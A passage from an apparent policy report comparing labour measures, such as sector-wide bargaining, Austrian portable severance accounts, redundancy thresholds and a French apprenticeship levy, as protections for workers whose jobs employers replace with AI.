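Sector-wide agreements cover people at small companies as well as large ones. In France, the labour ministry routinely extends such agreements to every employer in an industry, so they cover nearly all employees, although only about one in ten belongs to a union. German governments rarely do this. A 2022 EU directive requires member states to draw up a plan for raising coverage if agreements cover fewer than 80% of workers. But an agreement on pay doesn't protect anyone from AI unless the union and employers add terms about AI, and such agreements normally exclude the self-employed.

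Portable benefits belong to the worker instead of depending on one job. Since 2003, Austrian employers have paid 1.53% of each new employee's wages into a severance account that the employee keeps when changing jobs. The scheme has included many self-employed people since 2008. Someone paid €3,000 a month, 14 times a year as is usual in Austria, would build up about €6,400 in ten years before investment returns. That is less than half of the €15,000 in the German social plan described earlier. The employer pays the same whether or not it dismisses anyone, so the scheme doesn't discourage replacing people with AI, but it doesn't discourage hiring either.

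In the United States, portable benefits are mostly voluntary. A 2023 Utah law lets companies contribute to contractors' benefits without this counting as evidence that the contractors are employees. In Denmark, graduates who join an unemployment insurance fund within two weeks of finishing their course can claim a reduced benefit without having worked first.

If duties depended on an employer's total headcount, employers would find it harder to avoid them by cutting jobs slowly or across many sites. Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 moves in this direction by allowing a second redundancy threshold that counts dismissals across all of an employer's sites. The government planned to introduce this threshold in 2027. It would help the assistant managers in the 500 shops if it is set low enough, but it wouldn't count posts that the chain leaves empty.

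The reporting bill in the US Congress would cover such posts, but would only require companies to disclose them. The minimum staffing rules for television writers and dock cranes go further because they apply no matter who holds the job, but they cover only those industries.

France already has a rule that encourages large companies to take on young people. Companies with at least 250 employees pay an extra levy if apprentices and others on work-study contracts make up less than 5% of their staff. The rule wasn't written for AI, and the number of trainees it requires falls when a company shrinks. A company with 1,000 employees needs 50 trainees to avoid the levy, but only 25 if AI lets it shrink to 500.
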